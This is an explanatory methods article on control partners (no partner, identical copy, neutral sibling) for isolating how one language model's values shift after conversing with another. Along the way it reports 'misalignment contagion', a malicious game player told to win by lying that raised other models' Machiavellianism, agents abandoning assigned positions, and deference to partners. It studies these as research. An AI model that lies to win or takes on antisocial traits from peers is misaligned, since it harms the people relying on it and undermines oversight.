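# Control partners for isolating value-specific influence when language models talk to each other

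## Why a change after a conversation does not show that a partner's values caused it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and two of them can hold a conversation if software feeds each one's output to the other. After such a conversation, a model often answers questions about values differently than it did before. To find out why, an experimenter can replace its partner with a control partner, which matches the original in some respects but lacks the feature being tested, and see how much of the change remains. This matters in practice because companies now run models in groups. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "misalignment contagion" for bad behaviour that spreads from model to model through conversation, without retraining.

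Suppose a laboratory trains one model to favour personal achievement and a second to favour benevolence, then has them talk for twenty turns about what makes a career worthwhile. The achievement model's average score on a six-point benevolence scale rises from 3.1 before the conversation to 4.0 afterwards. The second model's values may have caused this rise, but it could also have come from random drift in the first model's answers, a tendency to agree with any partner, or decent arguments that a partner with any values could have made.

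The focal model is the achievement model, whose values the laboratory measures. Its partner supplies the other side of the conversation and can be a model, a fixed script or a text written by a human.

### How two models converse

Each side of the conversation is an instance, a running copy of a model with its own record of the text so far. Even if two instances share the same weights (the numbers set by training), neither has access to the other's text until the software passes it across. An instance reads its system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever set up the experiment, and the conversation so far, then writes one turn. The software copies that turn into the other instance's record, and the other instance replies.

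Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran twenty-turn debates this way. Both system prompts described the setting as an online discussion forum. One also gave its model a belief in favour of, for example, tuition-free college, and the other gave its model a belief against it. A neutral opening message started the exchange.

Chat models are trained to answer a user, and experiments tend to reuse that format. In the game transcripts that Chang and colleagues print, the focal model receives the other players' remarks as user messages. A partner's words therefore appear where a user's requests appeared during training, which is a reason to expect the model to be somewhat agreeable toward the partner, whatever the partner writes.

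Studies also differ in how much of the conversation each model sees. Ko and Geiping showed models the full history. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, showed each model only its own latest reply and those of its neighbours in a network. Because these are different treatments, a control partner must get the same one as the real partner.

### How a model comes to have a value

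Saying that a model has a value means only that its answers and choices lean a certain way fairly consistently. Much of the research takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Achievement belongs to Schwartz's self-enhancement group, which is opposite the self-transcendence group that includes benevolence.

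An easy way to give a model a value is to write it into the prompt. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) used a prompt that began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values achievement", followed by a sentence defining achievement, and did the same for the other nine values. The prompted models reproduced the circle of values fairly well, in that behaviours that went with self-enhancement tended not to go with self-transcendence. In the imagined case, a model that really moved toward benevolence would therefore probably also value achievement somewhat less, so the laboratory should measure both.

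Training changes a model's values more deeply than prompting does. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers in which one group's opinions made up anything from none to all of the examples. On questions that the training covered, the models' answers became more lopsided than the data. The lean also carried over, more weakly, to questions the training had left out. *Value Drifts* (2025) attributes most of the effect of post-training on values to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers, and found that later training on widely used preference datasets changed the resulting profile little. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, used a method between prompting and training, pushing models toward a value by adding a fixed direction to their internal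 activations while they wrote.

Whether a model's values come from prompting or training affects what a later shift can mean. Chang and colleagues suggest that attention to the system prompt fades as a conversation lengthens, so a model prompted to value achievement might lose that value simply because its instructions are now twenty turns back. A trained value does not have that weakness. But the conversation does not change the model's weights either, so a shift in a trained model is still a change in what it expresses with that conversation in its context, and it gives its old answers once the conversation is removed.

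### How to probe the values

A probe is the fixed set of questions or tasks that the experimenter gives before and after the conversation. The most common kind is the Likert item, a statement with a numbered scale of agreement. The benevolence items that Yehudai and colleagues used describe someone who cares for the people close to them, and the model rates how much it resembles that person from 1 to 6. A model that agrees with everything would look benevolent on such items. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) guard against this by using six statements, three worded toward each side of an issue, so that a model that agrees equally with all six scores zero, the midpoint.

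Chang and colleagues instead asked yes/no questions from a collection with a thousand per trait, and the score was the share of answers that fit the trait. Other probes ask for a choice. In one task that Yehudai and colleagues adapted from psychology, the model has 15 shekels and can either keep them or give them up so that an anonymous partner and a charity each get 15. The prompts in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) present a dilemma with two options and forbid compromise. A second model, the judge, then scores the answer on each of Schwartz's ten values. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) asked ten questions for each of 56 values and also used a judge, which scored every answer from 0 to 10.

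These probes do not agree well with each other. *STONIC* (2026) compared ratings with choices across 35 configurations and found that the ratings predicted what a model chose in a value conflict for only ten of them. Choices also changed with the order of the options, and the value labels changed with the scoring model. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a weak match between questionnaire answers and scenario choices in both humans and models. A rise from 3.1 to 4.0 on a questionnaire therefore shows only that the questionnaire answers changed, and the laboratory has to test separately whether the focal model would now give up the 15 shekels.

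Asking a model about its views can also change them, because the question and answer become part of the text the model reads next. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) deals with this by deleting each question and answer from the models' record before the conversation resumes.

### Four causes, one score

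Drift is a shift that occurs over a conversation, or over repeated questioning, whatever the partner's values are. If drift explains the 0.9 points, a partner with different values should produce the same change, and having no partner might too. Models' stances can change without a partner. In Fadel and colleagues' experiment, isolated agents lost an average of 44% of the variance in their stances. The replacement partner has to keep to the same subject, because drift can depend on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models moved from their usual assistant character over up to fifteen turns. It found little movement in conversations about coding or writing and a lot in therapy-like and philosophical ones, with each of three partner models.

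Drift is especially hard to separate from the partner's influence in the imagined case, because both would probably move the model in the same direction. Liscio and colleagues found that all three of their models, when unsteered, favoured universalism over power. Universalism is a self-transcendence value, like benevolence, and power is a self-enhancement value, like achievement. A model trained toward achievement that slips back toward ordinary assistant habits may well slip toward benevolence, the partner's value. An easy check is to swap the roles and see whether an achievement partner can move a benevolence model as far the other way.

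Deference means moving toward a position because someone stated it, beyond what the evidence given supports. It is usually called sycophancy when that someone is a user. If deference explains the change, the shift should follow the stated position, and the reasons should hardly matter. A partner that just repeats that people count for more than success should raise the score about as much as the benevolence model does, and one that repeats the opposite should lower it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) applies this logic to simulated users who agree, disagree or stay neutral. It treats a verdict that stays the same across all three as the model's own bias and one that follows the user as sycophancy. The evidence is less clear for conversations between models. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) points out that earlier studies of sycophancy in model debates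 had no control to separate the structure of the prompt from the content of what peers wrote.

The change could also come from argument exposure, the effect of reading arguments, regardless of who wrote them or whether there was a conversation. For example, the benevolence model may have made a good point that nobody remembers promotions at a funeral. If that point caused the change, a human's essay containing it should move the focal model equally far, and so should a partner trained toward achievement but told to argue the other side.

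The remaining possible cause is the partner's values themselves. If they cause the shift, it should change when the partner's values change and everything else stays the same. Beyond the partner's arguments and stated position, its values might affect which examples it picks, what it leaves unchallenged, or how it answers each thing the focal model writes. In the post-training experiments of Liu and colleagues, student models picked up a teacher model's value preferences from training material that contained no explicit opinion questions. This suggests that a model's output can convey a preference that no sentence in it states. But the students' weights were changing throughout training, so the result is weak evidence about what twenty turns of reading can do.

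### A controlled effect is a difference between two changes

Write D(P) for the focal model's average change on the probe when its partner is P:

D(P) = average over conversations of (score after − score before)

With the benevolence partner, D is 4.0 − 3.1 = 0.9. Now the laboratory repeats the experiment with a neutral sibling, a partner built from the same base model with the same amount of training but without the training toward benevolence. Say the focal model goes from 3.1 to 3.6. The controlled effect is

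D(benevolence) − D(neutral) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

and more than half of the original shift had nothing to do with the partner's benevolence.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues define the social part of a shift as the change with discussion minus the change without it, because a group run without this comparison "cannot separate peer influence from repeated surveying". Fadel and colleagues likewise subtract what isolated agents lose from what the same agents lose in a group. Their two runs share the same first round, so the starting points match exactly.

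Subtracting the change seen in control games can overturn a conclusion about a partner's influence. Chang and colleagues had three models play social dilemma games, sometimes all with the same default prompt and sometimes with one default, one benevolent and one malicious player. With Qwen2.5-72B, the default player's Machiavellianism score fell by 0.08 after the mixed games and by 0.09 after the all-default games. The controlled effect is therefore about zero, and the fall after the mixed games does not show that malicious company made Qwen less Machiavellian. With Llama-3.3-70B, the score rose by 0.36 after the mixed games and by 0.06 after the all-default games, a controlled effect of 0.30. That effect cannot be attributed to the malicious player alone, because the mixed games also replaced a second default player with a benevolent one.

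Subtraction also assumes that whatever the two conditions share adds the same amount to both. This assumption fails near the top of a scale, because a focal model that already scores 5.8 out of 6 has almost no room to rise with any partner. It also fails if the neutral conversation moves to a subject on which the model drifts less.

### What counts as the partner's influence

The 0.4 points in the example are value-specific influence in the broad sense, meaning the part of the focal model's shift that changes when only the partner's values change. They include the effect of any arguments the partner made because of its values, and of any deference to the position those values led it to state. In this broad sense, deference and argument exposure are ways the partner's values influence the focal model rather than competing explanations for the shift.

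In the narrow sense, value-specific influence is only the change that remains after we also account for matched arguments and deference to a speaker. That remainder might be 0.1 or zero.

The right sense depends on the question. A company deciding whether to let a badly trained model into a group of good ones needs the broad sense, because the damage is the same however it arrives. A researcher needs the narrow sense if they suspect that values pass between models in a way that reading the same case in a newspaper would not reproduce. The choice has to come before the controls, because a control that suits one question can be wrong for the other. Comparison with a neutral sibling answers the company's question but not the researcher's. A human-written text with the same arguments is a useful control for the researcher, but if the company subtracted the text's effect, it would remove most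 of the influence it was worried about, report an effect near zero and admit the bad model.

*ValueFlow* uses a good measure of influence but does not state which sense of influence it captures. Liu and colleagues plotted an agent's value score against the average score of the five responses it had just read, and took the slope as its susceptibility. The mean slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to about 0.6 for Gemma3-27B. Steady drift that occurs whatever the peers write does not affect the slope. Copying a stance and being persuaded by an argument both do, so the slope measures influence in the broad sense.

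Whatever a control partner has in common with the real one cancels in the subtraction, at least where the assumption of equal contributions holds.

| Control partner | What it keeps | What subtracting it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No partner | The probe and its repetition | Drift from repeated questioning |
| Identical copy: a second instance of the focal model with the same instructions (self-pairing) | A live conversation of the same length on the same subject | Drift from conversing |
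| Neutral sibling | The real partner's base model and amount of training, and a live conversation | Drift, and effects of the partner's general style and ability |
| Scripted partner: turns fixed in advance or replayed from an earlier conversation | The wording and stated positions, if the script reuses the real partner's turns | Effects of the words alone, leaving those of live response |
| Human-written transcript with the same content | The same points in the same order, at similar length | Argument exposure, and deference too if the text appears as a speaker's turns |

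## How far a model moves with no partner at all

The simplest control leaves the partner out. In the imagined case, the laboratory gives the achievement model the same instructions and probe and runs it for twenty rounds, keeping its earlier answers in its record but showing it no text from anyone else. Suppose its benevolence score goes from 3.1 to 3.3. Then D(none) = 0.2. Subtracting this from the 0.9-point change after the conversation with the benevolence model leaves 0.7.

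That 0.7 still includes any drift that comes from conversing at all, so it is probably too large as an estimate of value-specific influence.

A model with no partner still needs a prompt in each of the twenty rounds, and experimenters choose different ones. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, sent each agent the usual round message with the other agents' responses removed, while Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, used "Please reconsider your estimate" in place of the peer's message. The wording affects how often models change their answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked for second answers to multiple-choice questions with no peer information. A plain instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of the answers, and an instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%.

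The choice of model matters even more. On a different set of questions, Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing any peer's, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. GPT-4o changed 37% alone and 47% after seeing its peers' answers, so an experimenter without the control would have wrongly attributed much of that 47% to the peers. I don't expect these percentages to carry over to a values questionnaire, because the questions test knowledge and were ones on which copies of the model had initially disagreed, which selects for unstable answers. But the laboratory should measure D(none) separately for each focal model, and its control prompt should be the real prompt minus the partner's text, with no added invitation to think again.

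### What can move a model that reads only itself

Part of the movement is chance, because the same prompt can produce different answers unless the experimenter sets the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words) to zero. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave copies of a Qwen model a ten-item personality questionnaire twice with nothing in between. The absolute changes, summed over the questionnaire's five traits, averaged 0.76 and 0.71 points in two scenarios. At temperature zero, the totals were exactly zero.

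D(P) keeps the sign of each change, so chance movements up and down mostly cancel over many conversations. They do not cancel in a measure built from absolute changes, so a study using one can report a sizeable shift even when the model has not moved on average.

A model's own earlier text can also move its scores. If the record shows that the model rated a benevolence item 4, it may give a consistent answer and rate the item 4 again, or it may build on what it wrote and move further in the same direction. This effect depends on what the experimenter leaves in the record. If the experimenter deletes every question and answer, as Brockers and colleagues did, and the model writes nothing else, the last probe follows the same text as the first, so the two scores can differ only by chance.

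A model can also drift back toward its default. Brockers and colleagues separated a bias toward a model's usual stance on a topic from the effect of interaction, and found that fine-tuning on strongly opinionated statements shifted the point toward which opinions settled. A prompt that says to value achievement leaves the old default in place, so the model can return to it, whereas training can change the default itself. I therefore expect D(none) to be larger for a prompted achievement model than for a trained one.

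In the no-partner run, the model doesn't write messages to anyone, and no one addresses it. The transcript is also shorter because it has no partner's turns. If attention to the system prompt fades as text accumulates, as Chang and colleagues suggest, the run will show less of that fading than a conversation would.

### Ten agents, alone and in discussion

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Ten agents, all copies of one model, each received a one-sentence persona and a starting opinion on government subsidies for electric vehicles. One was a rural mechanic who doubted that the cars were practical, another an enthusiastic early buyer. The starting opinions were spread evenly between −0.8 and +0.8. In each of twenty rounds, every agent wrote a statement after reading everyone's statements from the previous round, and then answered the six-item survey. The score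 was

x = Σ wₖ sₖ (qₖ − 4) / (3 Σ wₖ)

where qₖ is the grade from 1 to 7 on item k, sₖ is +1 if the item favours subsidies and −1 if it opposes them, and wₖ is a fixed weight. With equal weights, an agent that gives 6 to the three favourable items and 2 to the three unfavourable ones scores +0.67.

The control kept the personas, the survey, the twenty rounds and each agent's memory of its own opinions, but removed the statements. The outcome was the standard deviation of the ten scores, which started at 0.47 for all six models. The paper reports the control's final standard deviation for gpt-4.1 and claude-opus-5. For the other four models, it can be calculated from the differences the paper reports.

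| Model | Final spread alone | Final spread after discussion | Raw change from 0.47 | Discussion minus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.16 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.39 | −0.08 |

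Discussion pulled the gpt-4.1 agents together more than the claude-opus-5 agents, although the raw changes suggest the reverse. The gpt-4.1 agents converged only mildly after discussion, but they moved apart when left alone, so the raw change shows only half of discussion's effect. The claude-opus-5 agents converged strongly, but they converged just as much without reading each other. The claude-sonnet-5 agents also ended closer together than they began, but they would have ended closer still without discussion.

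The differences come from a handful of runs per model, so I would not draw any conclusion from the +0.02. Discussion may still have affected claude-opus-5 even though the difference is near zero, because two groups can have the same spread around different opinions.

In a second set of runs, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the agents committed personas, five strongly for subsidies and five strongly against. These included a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity and the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending on principle. They used two measures to track how individual agents' scores changed. Displacement is the average absolute difference between an agent's first and last scores. Sign retention is the share of agents whose score ends on the side where it started.

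When run alone, every agent of all five models tested stayed on its side of the midpoint for twenty rounds. In discussion, all gpt-4.1 and gemini-3.7-flash agents still kept their side, but only 60% of claude-opus-5 agents did. Half of the agents that lost their side crossed the midpoint, and the rest presumably landed exactly on it, since a score of zero is on neither side. Displacement for claude-opus-5 was 0.51 in discussion and 0.26 alone. Agents therefore drifted without a partner even when they never changed sides, and reporting the raw 0.51 as peer influence would overstate that influence by a factor of about two.

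The gpt-4.1 agents moved no further in discussion with nine others (displacement 0.16) than they did when answering a survey twenty times alone (0.19).

The main weakness of this control, which the paper acknowledges, is that it removes the writing of statements along with the peers' text. The agents could in principle have lost their sides because they spent twenty rounds composing arguments about subsidies, regardless of who read them. I find that unlikely, since they were arguing for their own side, but the experiment cannot exclude it.

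### Writing with nobody to answer

Zheng and colleagues added the missing no-partner condition. Eight copies of the Qwen model each received a private brief about how to divide a budget. In the social condition, they talked in pairs for thirty rounds. In the solo condition, each copy made the same number of model calls but wrote only for itself. It reasoned about the budget, reconsidered it from another angle, then wrote down its current best view. The researchers instructed the solo copies not to address, quote or imagine another person.

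On the personality questionnaire, which had nothing to do with budgets, the total absolute change in the two scenarios was:

| Condition | Community grants | Workforce transition |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only, no rounds | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Thirty rounds of solo writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Thirty rounds of conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Comparing conversation with the brief alone gives an effect of about 0.9, and solo writing reproduces roughly three quarters of it. The remaining 0.2 or so could easily be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39), but eight social runs and five solo runs per scenario are too few to reliably detect a modest real effect. The two conditions are matched on the number of calls, but not necessarily on the amount of text.

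This result shows that a silent control can set the baseline far too low. It comes from one model and a personality questionnaire, so it does not show that three quarters of every shift in values during conversation comes from the model itself. In the imagined case, the laboratory should have the achievement model write twenty short reflections on what makes a career worthwhile, and use its shift after writing them as the baseline. If D(none) rises from 0.2 to 0.5 once the model has to write, then writing accounts for 0.3 of the 0.7 points attributed to the conversation under the silent control.

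Fadel and colleagues also kept the writing step in their solo condition. Their 25 persona-driven agents, run on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections for ten rounds. A solo agent saw the question and its own previous reasoning, and was asked to state its current honest belief in two or three sentences. A separate model then rated each text on a seven-point scale from strongly against to strongly for.

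The solo agents' variance fell by 43%, from 0.573 to 0.324, while the variance in groups of the same agents fell by 70% to 86%, depending on which agents could read each other. Groups ended with less variance than the matching solo run in 98 of 108 comparisons. The subsidy study uses standard deviation, the square root of variance, which falls by a smaller percentage. Measured that way, the solo agents' spread fell by only about a quarter, compared with 70% for claude-opus-5 with no partner.

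Nearly all of the solo fall in variance happened between rounds 1 and 2, and the variance then stayed flat for eight rounds, which does not look like gradual drift. The first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance, so a strongly opposed agent was to "argue forcefully and make no concessions to the other side". Later prompts dropped this instruction, and the paper acknowledges that the change may account for part of the fall. The group runs had the same change, so comparing the two conditions largely controls for it, but the 44% figure alone does not separate drift from the effect of the new instructions.

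A deeper problem with subtracting the solo loss of variance from the group loss is that the solo loss isn't a component of the group loss. Solo agents lost variance by becoming milder, with their average distance from neutral falling from 0.70 to 0.60. In groups, the average distance rose to 0.78, and variance fell because agents gathered on one side. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that held a stance ended on the same side. A laboratory that compares average benevolence scores should also look at the individual scores, in case its baseline and its real conversations reach similar averages in different ways.

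### When the baseline still contains company

A baseline with no intervention can still include partners. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), thirty agents rewrote their opinions over 33 rounds while two campaign agents, a proponent and a challenger, sent them messages for and against a claim. The baseline runs removed the campaigners, but each agent still read the opinions of four neighbours. Subtracting such a run isolates what the campaign added to a population that was already talking, but it cannot show how far an agent would have moved alone.

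Nasim and Fay tested eight claims, with twenty baseline runs for each and the same assigned starting attitudes every time. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average stance without campaigners fell by 0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the well-supported claim that vaccination has cut childhood mortality. On the MMR claim, this drift made up about two fifths of the raw change when both campaigners were active. Each topic therefore needs its own baseline, since a baseline from either of these two claims would have the wrong sign for the other.

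The populations also lost 29% to 45% of their variance on every claim, regardless of how far or in which direction the average moved. This is similar to the 44% loss that Fadel and colleagues found in solo agents, which read no other agents. These agents read four others in every round, so some of their loss may be peer influence.

### Checking that a partner takes its assigned side

Nasim and Fay found that the challenger raised acceptance of the childhood-mortality claim by 0.21 above the baseline, even though its job was to argue against the claim. This could be a backlash, or it could be evidence that models move toward the truth whatever they read.

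A more mundane explanation is that, on some claims, the campaigners often didn't argue the side they were assigned. A separate model classified every campaign message as arguing that the claim was true, that it was false, or neither, without knowing which campaigner had written it. Each batch included two sentences whose side was already known, and the researchers discarded any batch in which the classifier got one of these backwards. On vaccination, 58% of the challenger's messages argued for the claim. On MMR, 97% of the proponent's messages argued that the vaccine does not cause autism, often after openly declining the assignment, so both campaigners were arguing against the claim. On the claim that 5G networks harm health, the proponent argued its side in only 7% of messages. On the three contested claims and on genetically modified food, both campaigners argued as assigned in 76% to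 100% of messages.

If the laboratory's benevolence partner spends half its turns praising ambition, D(benevolence) measures a different kind of partner. No baseline can correct this, because the error is in the condition of interest. A judge should read the partner's turns with the speaker's name removed and record which value, if any, each turn favours. If the partner has trained values, the laboratory should also run the probe on the partner, since a model can hold a value without arguing for it in a given conversation.

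The check that the partner holds its position has to cover the whole conversation. In the subsidy study, four in ten of the committed claude-opus-5 agents no longer held their assigned side after twenty rounds of discussion, and such an agent would be a poor partner by the end even if its opening turns were perfect. Discarding the conversations in which the partner strayed could leave a sample of focal models that were less attached to their own values, because a partner may stray when the focal model argues well for achievement. It is safer to find topics and instructions with which the partner holds its position in a pilot run, and then keep every conversation.

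## Pairing a model with an identical copy

A model that writes twenty reflections alone has no partner to respond to. To include the effects of conversation in the baseline, the laboratory can have the achievement model talk with a second instance of itself. Many researchers call this self-play, but self-pairing is a plainer name because the two instances need not compete. The laboratory then subtracts the focal model's average change in this condition, D(copy), from the 0.9-point change after the conversation with the benevolence model.

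### Running the conversation

The laboratory starts two fresh instances with the same weights and system prompt. The opening message, number of turns and any limit on turn length should match the conversations with the benevolence model. The laboratory picks one instance as the focal model, then probes it before and after the conversation. It could probe the other instance too, but each instance has read everything the other wrote, so the two scores would not be independent and each conversation would still count as one data point.

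The temperature also has to be above zero. Otherwise every repetition would produce much the same text, and fifty runs would amount to one.

Two copies are no longer interchangeable once a conversation starts, because one opens and the other responds. The focal model should therefore open half of its conversations with its copy and half of those with the benevolence model. In a debate, the laboratory should also alternate which side each model argues. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a role-played argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The model's internal representations of what was factual flipped back and forth with the role it was playing. A probe run right after a turn could therefore detect the role as well as any lasting change.

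Test questions should not affect the conversation being studied. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds. They then returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and generated a new reply on a separate branch. The copies had different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and one to be joyful, so they were not fully identical partners. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. The researchers also ran a check in which the partner had an empty prompt, and concluded that the partner's instruction did not explain why the tested copy stopped following its own.

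### A copy has values too

Suppose the achievement model's benevolence score rises from 3.1 to 3.4 after it talks with its copy. D(copy) is then 0.3, and subtracting it from 0.9 leaves 0.6. The comparison with a neutral sibling left 0.4. The results differ because the copy's messages promote achievement, which keeps the focal model's benevolence score lower.

To see this in symbols, let c be the change that any conversation on the subject would cause, a the pull of an achievement partner and b the pull of a benevolence partner:

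D(copy) = c + a = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

D(benevolence) = c + b = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9

D(benevolence) − D(copy) = b − a = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

This comparison cancels the effect of conversing but not the effect of the copy's values, so the 0.6 is the difference between having a benevolent partner and having a like-minded one. A company can use that figure to predict what happens if it replaces one of two identical models with a different one. But the figure is larger than the distance the benevolence model moves the focal model from where a partner with neither value would have left it.

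The subtraction also doesn't remove the effects of other differences between the partners. If the benevolence model comes from another developer, it may write longer turns, argue better or raise points that the achievement model would never raise. The comparison best isolates the influence of the values when both partners share the focal model's weights and differ only in their instructions.

Even then, c may not be the same in both conversations. If the focal model drifts, its copy probably drifts the same way, and each then reads text that has already drifted. A benevolence partner might not drift with it, and then the subtraction removes more drift than the conversation with that partner contained.

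### Copies and mixed company in social dilemma games

Chang and colleagues' game experiment has this cleaner form, because all three players in each game share one set of weights. In the uniform games, all three get the default prompt, which describes a competitive game player. In the mixed games, the benevolent player's prompt adds that the player values cooperation, honesty and the well-being of others, while the malicious player is instructed to win by any means, lying if necessary.

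The players complete five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt, games in which the safest or most profitable choice for one player can leave the group worse off. In each round, every player writes one message of under 25 words and then decides separately whether to cooperate with each opponent. The researchers measure only a default player, because the default prompt appears in both settings. Trait scores run from 0 to 1.

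| Model | Trait | Change with copies | Change in mixed group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Agreeableness | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Machiavellianism | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agreeableness | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Machiavellianism | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Agreeableness | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.01 |

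Llama's Machiavellianism rose almost only in the mixed group. Its agreeableness fell by 0.32 in that group but also by 0.17 among copies of itself, so about half of the fall in the mixed group would probably have happened without a malicious player.

DeepSeek's Machiavellianism rose more than half as much among copies as it did in the mixed group. The study also measured psychopathy, willingness to use social engineering, and agreement that the ends justify the means. Averaged over all four antisocial traits, the change among copies was about 60% of the change in the mixed group for DeepSeek and 30% for Llama. Qwen's agreeableness and Machiavellianism each changed about equally in both settings.

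The changes among copies include partner influence as well as drift. The default prompt calls for competition, and when a copy defects, the focal model can react to the betrayal. Subtracting D(copy) therefore removes some partner influence along with the effect of playing the game.

Chang and colleagues tested whether each score changed from before to after the games, separately for the uniform and mixed games. They did not test whether the mixed games changed it more than the uniform games did. Instead, they pointed to traits that showed a statistically significant change in one setting but not the other. This is a poor substitute, because two nearly equal changes can differ in significance. With a fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, agreement that the ends justify the means fell by 0.03 among copies and by 0.02 in the mixed group, and only the first change counted as significant.

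A proper test treats the change in each game as one data point and compares the two sets of games. The standard error of the difference is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes in a setting and n is the number of games. Chang and colleagues do not report s, but it cannot be much above 1 when scores run from 0 to 1. Each model played about 120 games in each setting, so the standard error is at most about 0.13. Llama's difference of 0.30 in Machiavellianism is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be chance. This worst-case bound is too loose to settle the smaller differences for Llama and DeepSeek, which need the spread of the individual games.

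The benevolent player in the mixed games makes the 0.30 harder to interpret. It may have softened the focal model, in which case 0.30 understates the malicious player's effect, or it may have been an easy victim whose losses showed that malice works. The malicious player won or shared the win in 87% of a related set of mixed Llama games, in which the software kept repeating the system prompts. To separate the two players' effects, the researchers would need to run some games with two default players and one malicious player, and others with two default players and one benevolent player.

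### When the partner has different weights

In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) made the opposite comparison, keeping the instructions the same and changing the partner's weights. They paired GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in all four combinations for 20-round debates about the cause of climate change. The discussant had no assigned position, while the opponent argued for human causes, natural causes or a neutral position. Each combination had 120 debates, with the same mix of assigned positions. Both sides rated their own view from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

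As discussant, Gemini moved by −0.63 on average when its opponent was also Gemini and by −0.93 when its opponent was Luna. The difference is −0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to +0.3, calculated from the intervals that Siahkamari and colleagues report for the two shifts. Luna may therefore have had no more influence than a second Gemini. Without the same-model debates, the entire −0.93 shift would have appeared to be due to Luna.

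The study also shows how a measure of agreement can mislead when a model is paired with its copy. The gap between the two sides' ratings narrowed by 1.26 points in Luna–Luna debates and widened by 0.70 to 0.83 points in mixed ones, which could be misread as evidence that copies persuade each other and different models do not. The Luna discussants hardly moved, and the gap narrowed because the Luna opponents moved 1.23 points toward human causes, often giving up the position they were told to argue. They moved almost as far, 1.16 points, when they faced Gemini, so the identity of the discussant made almost no difference (0.07 points). Luna's own default view is the more likely cause, since Luna discussants with no assigned position started at 5.91 out of 6.

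Gemini opponents, by contrast, moved by an average of +0.07 against another Gemini and −0.79 against Luna, a controlled effect of −0.86. The shift against Luna was away from Luna's view, so neither persuasion nor deference explains it well. A laboratory that looked only at the size of the shift would have counted it as ordinary influence.

### What copies do to each other

Two copies can change a great deal without any outside influence. In its 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described Claude models talking to each other and named one recurring pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran such conversations recalls that basically all of them turned to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude, then to something like bliss. According to Anthropic's text, as quoted in Nautilus, the pattern emerged without intentional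 training for it.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested whether such conversations also change how a model answers surveys. They had each of six models talk to a copy of itself in 60-message dialogues that had no task and opened with "Hello!". They then gave each model its finished dialogue followed by one survey question at a time, so that no answer could affect the next. One survey has 18 statements about the world, such as "I tend to see the world as pretty safe". After the dialogues, the models on average described the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive.

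The other survey has 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, morality and reality. Answers shifted toward moral relativism, determinism and the view that nature is conscious, and away from mechanistic explanations. Several of these shifts appeared across models from different companies. A study that paired one of these models with a spiritual or relativist partner could easily credit the partner with changes that a copy also produces.

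Part of the change came from the prompt, which described both copies as AI agents with complete freedom to explore. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the surveys after this prompt alone. On the 18-statement survey, average scores with the prompt alone were between those after a bare identity sentence and those after the full dialogue. The laboratory should therefore take its "before" score with the system prompt already in place, so that D(copy) excludes the prompt's effect.

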